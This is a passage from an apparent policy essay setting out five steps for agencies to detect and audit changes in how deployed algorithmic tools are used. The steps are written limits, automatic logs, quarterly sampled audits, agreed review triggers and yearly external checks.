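A plan for detecting a change of use can be small and still be useful. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends that government agencies specify how they will detect drift and what would trigger a review, and keep a log of changes to each system. Five steps can extend these ideas from the software to how people use it.

1. **Write down the limits before deployment.** The manager responsible for the tool lists who may see its output, which actions may follow, what other evidence each action requires, and the threshold. The developer supplies the conditions under which it tested the tool.
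2. **Keep the records automatically.** The developer builds a log of users, connected systems, settings, outputs and review times. The deployer adds the reviewer's decision and the action that followed, under one case number.
3. **Read a random sample every quarter.** An internal auditor or inspector general who doesn't report to the unit's manager reads 200 files, or all of them if there are fewer, including cases where the reviewer agreed with the tool. With 200 files a quarter, the usual test would detect a rise from 5% to 15% about nine times in ten. At 20 minutes a file, the work takes about 67 hours.
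4. **Agree in advance what triggers a review.** A new user group, a new data connection or a lower threshold should trigger one immediately. So should a large rise over the first quarter in actions without independent evidence. The auditor needs the authority to suspend the new use until somebody has validated it.
5. **Let an outsider check once a year.** A regulator or state auditor examines the raw logs and rereads some of the files. The deployer publishes the totals, the number of cases behind them and every change to the limits.

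The deployer has to run most of these checks because it holds the case files. The developer can't run them instead, since even Flock's leadership reportedly didn't know that a federal agency was using its network. Small police forces could share a state auditor, and a military inspector general with the right clearance could read classified strike records and publish only the totals.
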